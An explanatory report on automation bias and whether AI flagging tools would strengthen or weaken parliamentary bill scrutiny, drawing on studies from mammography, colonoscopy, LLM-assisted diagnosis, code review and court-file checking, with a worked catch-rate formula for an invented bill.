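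The researchers tested the scores and marks together, so the trial can't separate their effects. The marks might have caused some omission errors that other parts of the system outweighed. Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, kept the AI's results hidden from the two radiologists while they read. If the AI's score was high enough, the scan went to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it, so the AI could add findings without influencing the first reading. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that this arrangement worked better than conventional reading.

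### Wrong suggestions and experienced readers

Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) tested how radiologists respond to wrong advice. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, and showed them ratings that the researchers had written but presented as the output of a new AI system. The first ten ratings were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

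*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes a similar test with brain scans. Nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels) with and without AI marks. The last two columns of the table cover scans on which the AI raised a false alarm.

| Readers' experience | Mammograms rated correctly after a correct suggestion | Mammograms rated correctly after a wrong suggestion | Brain scans rated clear without the AI | Brain scans rated clear with the AI's false alarm |
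|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

Experience helped in both tests, but it protected readers completely only in the brain scan test. That result is based on just 30 readings per group. The mammogram figures exaggerate the harm somewhat because they compare readings made with wrong suggestions to readings made with correct ones, which may have helped readers, rather than to unaided readings.

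The suggestions in the mammogram test were ratings of the whole image. A radiologist can check a mark by looking again at one spot, but checking an overall rating means repeating most of the assessment. Some flags on bills are like marks, such as a warning that section 4 of the kennels bill is about fees. Others are closer to ratings, such as a report that a minister's power is too wide. The adviser must consider the bill's purpose, the safeguards and the government's reasons before deciding whether to agree with that report.

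### Language models as advisers

This difficulty arises more often with language models, because they usually give doctors a written diagnosis or recommendation. In a trial by Goh and colleagues, 50 doctors worked through complex cases with their usual resources, and half could also consult OpenAI's GPT-4. The median reasoning score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The researchers suggested that the doctors gained so little because of poor prompting and attachment to first impressions, but they did not test either explanation.

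Later results are more favourable. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes another trial by Goh's team, in which GPT-4 helped doctors make better decisions about patient care but slowed them down, and a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, in which AI improved diagnosis whether doctors consulted it before or after forming their own view. But doctors working with AI did not reliably do better than the AI alone.

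Those trials used the models' own advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* measured how much deliberate errors in the advice harmed doctors' diagnoses. The participants were 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. Half the doctors received unaltered advice, while the others received advice with errors inserted in three of the six cases.

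The doctors given faulty advice scored 73.3% on average, against 84.9% for the others. The first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases for the doctors given faulty advice and 90.5% for the others. These averages include the three cases without planted errors. If the groups did equally well on those, the gap in first-choice accuracy on the other three was close to 29 percentage points. Training did not fully protect these doctors from faulty advice. It may have helped, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

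Citations can make wrong advice more persuasive. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 doctors answered questions about skin conditions. They first answered alone, then could revise their answers after seeing a language model's answer with its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

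In 48 of the study's decisions, the doctor had been right and the model wrong. Doctors kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they judged that none of the sources supported the model's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they judged that at least one did. The numbers are small, and doctors may have been less sure of themselves on the questions where the sources looked convincing. But all of them had been asked to assess the sources, so checking a citation did not always stop them from abandoning a correct answer. An adviser who opens the Act that a flag cites could be misled in the same way.

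Doctors may be misled as easily by people as by AI. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy by a similar amount whether they believed it came from an AI system or a human expert. Senators who read a draft by their legal staff might face a similar risk. Clinicians were also more likely to defer to an AI suggestion if they saw it before forming their own opinion, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*.

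Doctors' unaided judgement is often poor too. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), doctors without AI advice chose the best treatment for complicated infections only 47.1% of the time. Advice can be wrong fairly often and still improve the average decision when the baseline is that low, but there is no comparable baseline for committee advisers.

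### Errors in messages the AI had drafted

Some committee staff may use AI to draft comments on a bill as well as to find defects. Biro and colleagues (2025) tested a similar arrangement in a simulation with 20 family doctors. Each doctor reviewed 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies and could edit them before sending. The researchers had planted errors in four of the drafts.

In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 doctors missed an average of two thirds of the four faulty AI-generated drafts, and only one doctor corrected all four. At least 13 doctors missed each faulty draft. They caught missing information about as often as other errors. Afterwards, 90% of the doctors agreed that the drafts were trustworthy and 75% that they were safe to use.

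The study had no group who checked drafts written by a colleague, so it can't show how many of these misses came from trusting AI and how many from ordinary careless proofreading. A committee has better protection than a patient, at least against mistakes in the text of a draft comment, because several people may read the comment and the minister can reply.

### Do people lose the skill?

Doctors who rely on AI might also get worse at working without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, partly to find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark possible growths on the screen during the examination. In one randomised trial of 685 patients, doctors found at least one adenoma in 54.8% of patients with AI and 40.4% without it.

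Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied examinations done without AI by 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced such a system. The doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) in the three months before the system was introduced, and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) in the three months after.

The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for some other factors, but they had not randomly assigned when or for whom doctors used AI. Sánchez lists changes over time, seasonal variation and a different mix of patients as possible explanations. For example, doctors might have reserved AI for patients who were more likely to have adenomas, leaving fewer to find in the other examinations.

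A later Norwegian trial followed doctors for longer. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 doctors' results before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The trial covered 5,013 colonoscopies and counted those in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 mm.

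| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Neither group was significantly better or worse afterwards than before. Six of the 13 doctors found growths less often than at the start, five found them more often, and two stayed about the same. The trial could have missed a small loss of skill, particularly among the inexperienced doctors, some of whom did only a few examinations in the last phase. Their growing experience might also have hidden a loss.

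The two studies may both be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear once the AI is gone. They also cite research showing that doctors' eyes travel less across the screen when AI is marking it, which could be a habit that carries over to unaided work.

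Two other studies found no decline. Okumura and colleagues followed doctors for three years and found that their detection rates without AI did not fall after it was introduced. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) concluded that training with AI improved doctors' later work, but they studied only six doctors. Overall, the evidence for lasting loss of skill is weak.

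A parliament that used AI on some bills and not others would resemble the Polish hospitals more than the Norwegian ones. Its advisers would alternate between reading with and without AI, and the habit of searching more narrowly with it might persist when they read without it. No study appears to have tested this with legal staff. Junior advisers might instead learn from good flags, which would show them kinds of defect they had never seen.

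### What doctors can find out later

In the experiments with the worst results, researchers had planted many errors. About a third of the suggestions were wrong in the main part of Dratsch's test, and one group in the Pakistani trial received wrong suggestions in half its cases. Such experiments show how much harm an error does, but a tool's overall effect also depends on how often it is wrong. In the Swedish screening trial, the AI made mistakes at its natural rate, and its benefits appear to have outweighed any harm from those mistakes.

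The tasks also differed. Sánchez suggests that AI helps most when it points to a specific finding that a doctor can easily check, and helps less when checking its answer takes as much work as reaching one independently. The better results in mammography and colonoscopy fit this explanation, but no trial has tested it directly. If it is right, flags on cross-references would be safer to use than flags on rights or delegated powers.

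Doctors can also find out who was right. When a radiologist recalls a woman, further tests and a biopsy can show whether she has cancer. If a radiologist clears a woman who has cancer, the cancer often shows up before her next screening, as an interval cancer. The Swedish researchers could therefore count false alarms and misses among women whose scans nobody had flagged.

Doctors can even go back to the original scan. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-examined the earlier mammograms of 119 women with interval cancers. They found visible signs of cancer in 37 and nothing suspicious in the other 82. Without that review, someone might have blamed the original reader for missing all 119.

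Bills have no routine equivalent of a biopsy. People noticed the Estonian gambling error within weeks, partly because its effect on tax was obvious. But if a kennel owner loses a licence and the Act provides no appeal, the owner may simply close the business. A court might rule on an over-wide power years later, if a minister uses it and somebody can afford to sue. Even then, the ruling would not show whether a reviewer could have spotted the problem in the bill.

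Without such checks, a poor tool can stay in use for a long time. Hundreds of US hospitals used Epic's software to warn of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, before anyone outside the company had evaluated it. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it had missed two thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors had seen the alerts one patient at a time, so they could not see the overall pattern. Committee advisers could miss a similar pattern, because they would see a tool's flags one bill at a time.

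Feedback may not be enough to correct people's trust in AI either. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) reported in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* that doctors struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts AI suggestions. Advisers would have much less of that evidence than doctors do.

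## What happens when people review text that AI has already marked?

In experiments, people reviewing AI-marked text often accept most of the flags, but they don't always find more of the serious defects. Experienced programmers who started from an AI's comments found no more serious faults than programmers working alone. But law students who checked court files with an AI assistant made fewer errors and finished sooner. None of the participants were legislative staff, and the law students are the closest match.

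### Programmers with a list of comments

Before programmers add a change to a shared program, a colleague usually reads it and comments on any faults. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, tested how this review changes when the reviewer starts from an AI's comments. Twenty-nine developers, with an average of 11 years of programming experience, completed 72 reviews of short programs in which the researchers had planted defects such as duplicated code, misleading documentation and logic errors.

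The developers did a third of the reviews unaided. For another third, they started from a review by OpenAI's GPT-4. For the rest, they started from a list that covered every seeded defect. The researchers had written this list but told the developers it came from an AI. The developers could delete, edit or add comments.

| Result | Unaided | With GPT-4's review | With the complete list |
|---|---|---|---|
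| Issues on the list, average | – | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| Issues kept from the list, average | – | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| Issues in the final review, average | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Seeded defects in the final review | 50% (median) | 50% (median) | Usually 100% |
| Minutes spent, average | 42 | 56 | 57 |
| Different lines that all the reviews together commented on | 484 | 371 | 407 |

On average, developers kept 89% of the issues GPT-4 raised. (The share calculated from the table is lower, probably because the 89% is an average of each review's percentage.) Many of these issues were minor. One comment called a method's logic sound and suggested adding notes to explain it. But GPT-4 missed a serious error in a number-conversion program, which used base 8 instead of base 16.

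Two other developers rated the severity of the issues from 1 to 3. The seeded defects averaged 2.2, the extra issues that unaided developers found averaged 1.8, and GPT-4's extra issues averaged 1.6. The raters often disagreed, though seldom by the full two points, so the gap between 1.8 and 1.6 means little. The clearer result is that GPT-4's help made reviews longer but did not lead developers to find more of the seeded defects, which had the highest average severity.

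GPT-4's reviews already contained 42% of the seeded defects on average. Developers who used the reviews typically finished with 50%, so they can't have added many themselves. If they had found the remaining defects at the same rate that unaided developers found defects in the whole program, they would have reached about 70%. This estimate is rough, partly because the defects GPT-4 missed may have been harder to find than average, but omission errors would produce a gap of this size.

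The developers still added about five issues of their own to GPT-4's list, compared with nearly eight in an unaided review. Some of that drop is harmless, because the developers didn't need to repeat issues already on the list.

Developers commented on about as many lines per review with the AI as without it, but those who had the same list tended to comment on the same places more than unaided developers did. In one program, three unaided reviewers raised eight issues in places where neither of the others had commented, compared with three issues for three reviewers who had GPT-4's list. Part of this overlap is automatic, since anyone who keeps a flag comments on the flagged line. Even so, a committee could lose some of the benefit of having several readers if they all start from the same list.

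People also pay uneven attention when they review without software. Tufano and colleagues describe an experiment by Fregnan and colleagues in which 106 people were more likely to find bugs in the files they inspected first. The later clauses of a long bill may likewise get less attention.

Developers took longer on average to review code when they had an AI review, though the difference could be due to chance. Even the complete and correct list of comments didn't speed them up, because they still had to understand each comment and check it against the code.

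Tufano and colleagues acknowledge that, with only 24 reviews in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit. The longest program had 528 lines. Some developers may also have had no experience with AI reviews, and so no basis for deciding how much to trust them.

### Newer models and ordinary work

GPT-4 is now an old model, and current models catch a much larger share of defects in code. A more complete list of flagged defects leaves fewer for the reader to find, so the same narrowing of attention might do less harm. But there is little evidence on how reviewers behave when given such a list. Yang and colleagues warned in 2026 against trusting AI reviews too much, but the controlled experiment they cited was still the one with GPT-4.

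More recent studies mostly look at records of real projects, and some suggest that programmers trust AI far less at work than in experiments. In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026), programmers adopted 16.6% of the code changes that AI agents suggested, compared with 56.5% of those that people suggested. Programmers risk nothing by leaving a comment in an experimental review, but a bad change to a real program can cause trouble for months.

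Acceptance was much higher at Beko, a home appliance company. Cihan, Haratian and colleagues (*Automated Code Review In Practice*, 2024) found that developers there marked 73.8% of an AI tool's comments as resolved, meaning they had made the suggested change. The average time to close a proposed change rose from 5 hours 52 minutes to 8 hours 20 minutes after the company introduced the tool. The study compared the periods before and after this, and the trend differed between projects, so the tool may not have caused the whole increase.

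Even reviewers who reject most flags may neglect the unmarked parts. About half the developers surveyed for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) had worried, after relying on an AI review, that they had not examined a code change closely enough themselves. Their worry matches the behaviour in Tufano's experiment, though it doesn't prove that they missed anything.

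Readers who follow an AI's flags can miss the defects it leaves out. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) examined reviews of instruction files, which set rules for AI coding agents. Reviewing these files is like reviewing bills in that reviewers must ask whether a rule should exist and whether another is missing. Missing content accounted for 24.6% of human reviewers' comments and 5.4% of the AI's, while formatting accounted for 2.8% of the human comments and 19% of the AI's.

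The researchers then asked three AI reviewers to examine changes on which people had raised 1,912 concerns. The best reviewer reproduced 3.9% of those concerns. The scoring was strict, and human comments are an imperfect standard because, as Yang and colleagues point out, some are arbitrary and an AI may raise valid points that people missed. But advisers who read only the passages that such a tool flagged would probably stop raising many of the concerns they raise now.

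### Suggestions that helped people find more

An experiment at OpenAI had a more encouraging result. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) asked paid reviewers to list every flaw they could find in short summaries of longer passages. Reviewers who also saw up to eight flaws suggested by a language model listed about 50% more flaws than those who didn't.

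A longer list of flaws could simply contain more mistakes, so the researchers also used summaries with a deliberately hidden flaw. Reviewers found that flaw 45% of the time with the model's suggestions and 27% of the time without them. The people who had written these summaries judged 71% of assisted reviewers' comments valid, compared with 73% of unassisted reviewers' comments. Assisted reviewers therefore found more real flaws without making a noticeably larger share of invalid comments. The biggest increase was in minor flaws, but they also found more major and critical ones.

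Even in this study, the suggestions partly replaced the reviewers' own search. Assisted reviewers accepted about as many suggested flaws as unaided reviewers found in total. Their own total was about 50% higher, so they must have found roughly half as many flaws by themselves as unaided reviewers did. The model's list still added more flaws than it displaced, whereas GPT-4's review of code did not do so for the serious defects.

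The task differed from bill review in two important ways. First, the researchers told reviewers to read only as much of the passage as they needed, while at least one adviser on a scrutiny committee is supposed to read the whole bill. Second, many of the model's suggestions concerned information missing from the summary, which a reviewer could confirm against the original passage, but a bill has no original to check against. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) also notes that these tasks were relatively simple, and that harder problems allow a wider and more open-ended range of errors.

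In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) applied the method to code, training a model called CriticGPT to criticise programs that ChatGPT had written. Contractors, who typically had five years of Python programming experience, also wrote critiques, which took around 50 minutes each. Sometimes they started from CriticGPT's draft.

Contractors who started from a CriticGPT draft wrote more thorough critiques than contractors without one, but no more thorough than CriticGPT's own. They mainly removed false alarms, so their critiques contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's, though more than those of unaided contractors. They often kept or deleted suggestions and less often added new ones. If committee advisers worked like this, they would make the AI's list of defects more accurate but add few that it had missed.

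CriticGPT also found faults in work that a person had already approved. The researchers ran it on ChatGPT answers that one contractor had rated flawless. When it reported a problem, they asked people to review the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewers agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate test without critiques, second reviewers rated supposedly flawless answers this poorly only 6% of the time. The comparison makes the model look somewhat better than it is, because the first group included only answers it had flagged. The result still suggests that flags can be useful after a person has finished reading, although reviewers did not confirm a serious problem in about three quarters of the flagged answers.

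### Court files and a fixed checklist

The strongest evidence from legal work concerns default judgments, which courts issue when a defendant does not respond to a claim. The Superior Court of Los Angeles County has its staff check up to 30,000 such debt cases a year. Its research attorneys have about four minutes per case.

In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) first audited 188 cases in which the court had ruled for the company claiming the debt. They found that 4% had defects that should have prevented any judgment, 10% should have ended in a smaller award, and 32% needed an amendment before judgment. The researchers then worked with the court's judges and attorneys to build an AI assistant. For each of seven legal requirements, it reports whether the case complies and quotes the relevant passages from the court papers.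 Users can click a quote to see it on the original page.

The researchers randomly assigned 66 law students to work with or without the assistant. After 80 minutes of training, each student reviewed 12 cases, spending up to ten minutes on each. Both groups had to give an answer on every requirement. The table covers the three requirements on which errors fell significantly and one on which they hardly changed.

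| Requirement | Correct without assistant | Correct with assistant | Reduction in errors | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment date and legal time limit | 78% | 88% | 47% | 34% |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 95% | 62% | 30% |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 92% | 48% | 31% |
| Amount requested is consistent with the original claim | 90% | 91% | 5% | 24% |

Much of the improvement came from students objecting to fewer sound cases. For defects that a company could fix by amending its claim, students with the assistant correctly passed 82% of sound cases, compared with 69% without it, while the share of defective cases they caught rose only from 86% to 89%. With the assistant, they caught 94% of cases with inconsistent amounts, compared with 61% without it, but the researchers caution that this difference reflects only one or two cases.

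Students using the assistant followed some of its wrong recommendations on questions that unaided students had answered correctly, but they still caught most of its mistakes. On six of the seven requirements they were slightly more accurate than the assistant alone, although these differences could be due to chance. This result is better than that of McAleese's study, where people working with the model were no more thorough than the model alone.

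The court's own staff might respond differently. They know the work better than the students but have less than half the time, so they might rely more on the recommendations. The students used the assistant for only one session. Worledge and colleagues plan a year-long study at the court, which could show whether users become more careless or learn where the assistant makes mistakes.

The checklist alone may have helped. In a sample of 92 requests, the court had rejected none on these grounds, although six had major defects. The unaided students rejected 73% of the cases with such defects. They had more time than court staff, but also an explicit list of questions, which the court does not normally use. Scrutiny committees already work from fixed grounds, so they may have some of this benefit without AI.

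Worledge and colleagues also describe an experiment by Nielsen and colleagues in which 206 law students read legal complaints with different kinds of AI help. Highlighted passages cut their time by 30% without a measurable loss of quality. AI summaries improved neither speed nor quality.

### Checking answers that are usually right

If most of an AI tool's flags are correct, advisers have reason to expect that the next one is too. This expectation can lead to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes.

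Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested 106 freelancers on 48 hard two-choice questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Participants read an answer and explanation from GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time. Participants knew that GPT-4's answers were usually but not always correct. They then spent about 20 minutes researching each question online without AI.

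Participants' own research made them more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. They finished with 74% of their answers correct, about the same as the model alone. Half of them had also received AI-written questions to guide their research, but this group did no better, scoring 73%. Paying some participants $15 for each correct answer did not remove the effect.

Recchia and colleagues suspect that people treated support for any part of an explanation as support for its conclusion. An adviser could accept a flagged conflict with another Act just because that Act contains the section the tool cited. But the experiment doesn't show that GPT-4's answers caused the misplaced confidence. The questions were difficult, and people who researched them unaided might also have become more confident in a plausible wrong answer.

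Ten other people answered the questions without seeing GPT-4's answers and scored 73% on average. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people who had seen the model's answers, while two others scored only 50% and 58%. The group was too small to support a firm conclusion, and people were not assigned to it at random. Seeing the AI's answers may have pulled everyone towards its level, helping weaker participants and holding back stronger ones. If so, a committee that relies on one excellent lawyer could do worse if that lawyer saw the AI's answers first.

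Seeing the case for more than one answer may help. In an earlier experiment by the same team, 192 people discussed questions with a chatbot, and half of them first read AI-written arguments for both possible answers. Those who did were more accurate when the chatbot's preferred answer was wrong, but not significantly more accurate overall. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested showing people a model's two most likely answers to questions where the model had low confidence. This raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the model was right and made no significant difference when it was wrong.

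How the AI presents its help also affects how much people rely on it. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) studied people checking whether AI-written statements were true. People relied too much on an assistant that showed its verdict, explanation and confidence, but their trust better matched its accuracy when it showed only search results and evidence. The equivalent for a bill would be to show an adviser the two clauses side by side without saying that they conflict.

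### Why the results differ

The law students had to give an answer on all seven requirements, even those where the software had found no problem, and the assistant offered evidence on each one. The programmers' search was open-ended, so they had to decide how long to keep looking after they had dealt with the list. Flags seem less likely to narrow attention when the task forces people to cover everything.

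The checklist's protection extends only to the items on it. The default judgment study did not count defects outside the seven requirements, so it could not have detected narrowed attention there. A scrutiny committee's principles are broader than those requirements. An adviser must read every clause to decide whether a bill makes rights depend on decisions that nobody can review, while a student can check whether a claim includes the debtor's address by reading a few pages.

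Flags also help more when people can check them quickly. A student could open a quoted payment date and confirm it in seconds. The assistant saved the most time on requirements that otherwise meant searching many pages for one fact. It saved less on tracing who had owned the debt, which took more reasoning. Recchia's participants had no quick way to check, and they often failed to detect a wrong answer after 20 minutes of research. This fits Sánchez's explanation of the mixed results in medicine.

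Part of the disagreement comes from what researchers counted. In Tufano and colleagues' study, GPT-4's help increased the number of issues in the programmers' reviews by 53%, almost the same as the increase in Saunders's experiment. The study would look like a success on that count alone, but it looks much worse on whether reviewers found the serious defects the researchers had planted. The choice of measure doesn't explain all of the disagreement, because Saunders and colleagues made a similar check and still found an improvement.

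The remaining difference may come from how well people did without help. Unaided reviewers found the hidden flaw in a summary only 27% of the time, so they had a lot of room to improve. The programmers found half of the seeded defects unaided, slightly more than GPT-4 had listed. Recchia and colleagues cite a review of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to beat both when people were better at the task than the AI.

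Committee advisers could be better or worse than software at finding defects, depending on the defect. If they are better at noticing missing provisions, they would lose that advantage by spending the available time on the defects the software flagged.

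## When does flagging add to a committee's scrutiny, and when does it subtract?

Flagging improves scrutiny when the extra defects it helps a committee find outweigh the defects the committee stops finding elsewhere in the bill. In the invented example below, the committee finds more defects with flagging than without it, but misses more of the important ones.

### A formula for the joint catch rate

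The joint catch rate is the share of a bill's defects that the tool and its readers find together:

joint catch rate = a × k + (1 − a) × u

In this formula, *a* is the share of defects that the tool flags, *k* is the share of those true flags that readers accept, and *u* is the share of unflagged defects that readers catch while they have the tool. Flagging helps if the result is higher than *h*, the share of defects that readers catch without the tool.

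Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, used an equivalent formula for breast screening, in terms of missed cancers. They also considered a model in which the software simply adds its findings to the reader's own, but thought that model unsafe because people may search differently with software to help them.

Readers don't accept every true flag, so *k* is usually below 1. In *Computer-Aided Diagnosis Improves the Detection of Clinically Significant Prostate Cancer on Multiparametric-MRI*, three inexperienced readers found more cancers with software than without it, and took 66 seconds per scan instead of 170. But the software alone would have found even more, because the readers dismissed some of its correct marks.

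The defects a tool misses may be harder for everyone to find, so a low *u* compared with *k* does not prove that the tool has narrowed people's attention.

### An invented bill with 20 defects

Suppose a bill has 20 defects and a committee would find 10 of them unaided, so *h* is 0.5. The tool flags 12 of the defects, and the committee accepts 90% of these flags, which gives 10.8 defects on average. It finds only 10% of the other 8, which adds 0.8. The total is 11.6, slightly more than the 10 it would find without the tool.

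The committee reaches this total by finding 4.8 more of the 12 flagged defects than it would have found unaided, and 3.2 fewer of the 8 unflagged defects.

Now suppose the defects the tool flags are mostly wrong cross-references, while those it doesn't flag include missing rights of appeal and overly broad powers. If each defect of the first kind is worth one point and each of the second kind is worth five, the unaided committee scores 26 points, with 6 from the first kind and 20 from the second. With the tool, it scores 14.8.

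The weight of five is arbitrary, but a much smaller weight would also reverse the result. With *u* at 0.1, the tool does harm if an unflagged defect matters more than 1.5 times as much as a flagged one.

The table shows how the result changes with *u*.

| Catch rate on unflagged defects (*u*) | Defects found, out of 20 | Weighted score, out of 52 |
|---|---|---|
| No tool | 10.0 | 26.0 |
| 0 | 10.8 | 10.8 |
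| 0.1 | 11.6 | 14.8 |
| 0.3 | 13.2 | 22.8 |
| 0.38 | 13.8 | 26.0 |
| 0.5 | 14.8 | 30.8 |

Measured by the number of defects found, this tool helps even if readers ignore all the unflagged text. With a weaker tool that flagged only 8 defects, readers would have to find at least 23% of the other 12 to match an unaided reading.

On the weighted score, the break-even point is 0.38, which means readers would need to keep about three quarters of their unaided catch rate on the unflagged defects. In Skitka's first experiment, students with the aid caught about 61% as many of the events it failed to announce as students without it did. The ten NHS mammogram readers kept about 55% of their unaided rate on the cancers the AI missed. The code review experiment with GPT-4 suggests a bigger drop than either of these.

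If the invented committee kept 55% to 61% of its unaided rate, it would find about 13 defects instead of 10, but its weighted score would fall from 26 to about 22 or 23. These percentages come from flying and reading X-rays, which are very different from reviewing bills, so they only show that a loss of this size is plausible.

### The cost of false alarms

Suppose the tool also raises 28 false alarms, and an adviser needs ten minutes to dismiss each one. Dismissing them all would take 4 hours 40 minutes. The formula doesn't include time, but an adviser with a fixed deadline would have to take those hours from reading the rest of the bill, which would lower *u*.

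In this example, 70% of the flags are false. The models that checked privacy policies did worse, as 85% of the contradictions they reported were false. AI reviewers of scientific papers did much better in *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), where a panel judged fewer than 10% of most systems' flags clearly false. At that rate, the 12 true flags would come with only one or two false alarms.

The averages in that study combine kinds of flag with very different error rates. Among the leading systems, 30% of the flags about mathematics were false in astrophysics papers and 67% in machine learning papers, compared with 3% of flags about general issues. A bill checker could likewise be reliable on cross-references but usually wrong about conflicts with other Acts.

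Some false alarms also take far longer than ten minutes. Stanciuc (2026), in *Roberta Metsola warns MEPs that AI cannot replace debate in EU lawmaking*, reports that a member of the European Parliament received wrong legal advice from an AI tool, and the institution's lawyers needed two days to prove it wrong. One flag like that would take longer than all 28 in the example.

### What the example assumes

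The example assumes that the unaided committee is equally good at finding both groups of defects. If it instead finds 70% of the defects the tool flags and 20% of the others, it still finds 10 in total, but its weighted score is only 16.4. The tool then lowers its score by 1.6 points instead of 11.2. If the committee finds 40% of the flagged defects and 65% of the others, its unaided score is 30.8 and the tool lowers it by 16 points. Narrowed attention is therefore most harmful when people are good at finding the defects that the tool misses.

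Strigini and colleagues showed why this also matters when developers improve a tool. Using invented figures that they considered realistic, they classed 90% of cancers as easy and 10% as difficult, then cut the software's miss rate to a tenth for one group at a time. Doing this for the easy cancers reduced the share of all cancers that readers missed only from 18.9% to 18.7%, because readers already found most of the easy cancers the software missed. Doing it for the difficult cancers reduced the share to 17.1%. By the same logic, a committee whose advisers rarely miss wrong cross-references would gain little from a tool that became better at finding them.

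The example also keeps *u* fixed while the tool's own catch rate changes. Readers might pay less attention as a tool improves, so a higher *a* could lower *u*. Strigini and colleagues thought radiologists might not notice such an improvement, because cancers are rare and the software seldom missed them. Advisers would also find it hard to notice, because most of a tool's misses on bills are never discovered.

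A single *u* for the whole committee can also hide differences between people. *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions* (Povyakalo, Alberdi and Strigini, 2013) reanalysed the work of 50 professionals on 180 mammograms because common methods of assessment can miss the harm that computer aids do. An average could stay the same while a tool helps a weak adviser and hinders a strong one. On committees where members discuss only what an adviser has drafted, the adviser's *u* matters far more than the members'.

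Finally, the formula counts only defects a committee finds. It leaves out commission errors, such as wrongly stating in a published report that a bill conflicts with another Act.

### A similar calculation for food benefits

Chohlas-Wood (2026) made a larger calculation of this kind in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, for the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program, which helps low-income households in the United States buy food. The simulation used real records of payment errors but assumed that the AI would flag 80% of the errors visible in a case file and that 80% of its flags would be correct. It also assumed that staff would spend five minutes on each flag and correct 80% of the real errors they checked.

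The simulated AI could not flag errors that left no evidence in the file, such as the omission of income from a job the applicant never disclosed. A missing appeal provision is slightly easier to detect, because a reader can see from the bill that the council can revoke licences.

From October 2027, states with payment error rates of 6% or more will have to pay part of the cost of benefits. In the simulation, 27 jurisdictions started at or above that rate. AI flags alone brought 19 of them below 6%, ordinary reviews of high-risk cases brought 25 below it, and using both brought 26 below it. Using both usually cost about a seventh as much as ordinary reviews.

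These results favour flagging, even though Chohlas-Wood assumed that staff would not look for other errors in a flagged case, which makes *u* zero for those cases. But staff still searched the unflagged cases, and Chohlas-Wood also assumed that these ordinary reviews were slower and less successful than flag checks. The District of Columbia narrowly missed the target, partly because nobody looked for unflagged errors in flagged cases.

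AI alone brought between 14 and 27 jurisdictions below 6%, depending on which errors it was assumed to detect. A benefits agency can also weigh its errors in dollars, while a committee has no agreed way to compare a wrong cross-reference with an unjustified search power.

### Saved time and a crowded agenda

Over several years, flagging could also change how a committee works by affecting its budget, its agenda and the skills of its staff. Some of these effects are supported by documentary evidence, but much of what follows is conjecture.

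If a flagging tool saves a committee time, the committee might spend it on policy scrutiny. But the Australian Senate's scrutiny committee does not primarily consider a bill's policy, so it would have to change its remit or find other technical work to do. New Zealand's subject committees already do both technical and policy scrutiny, so they could shift the time to policy more easily.

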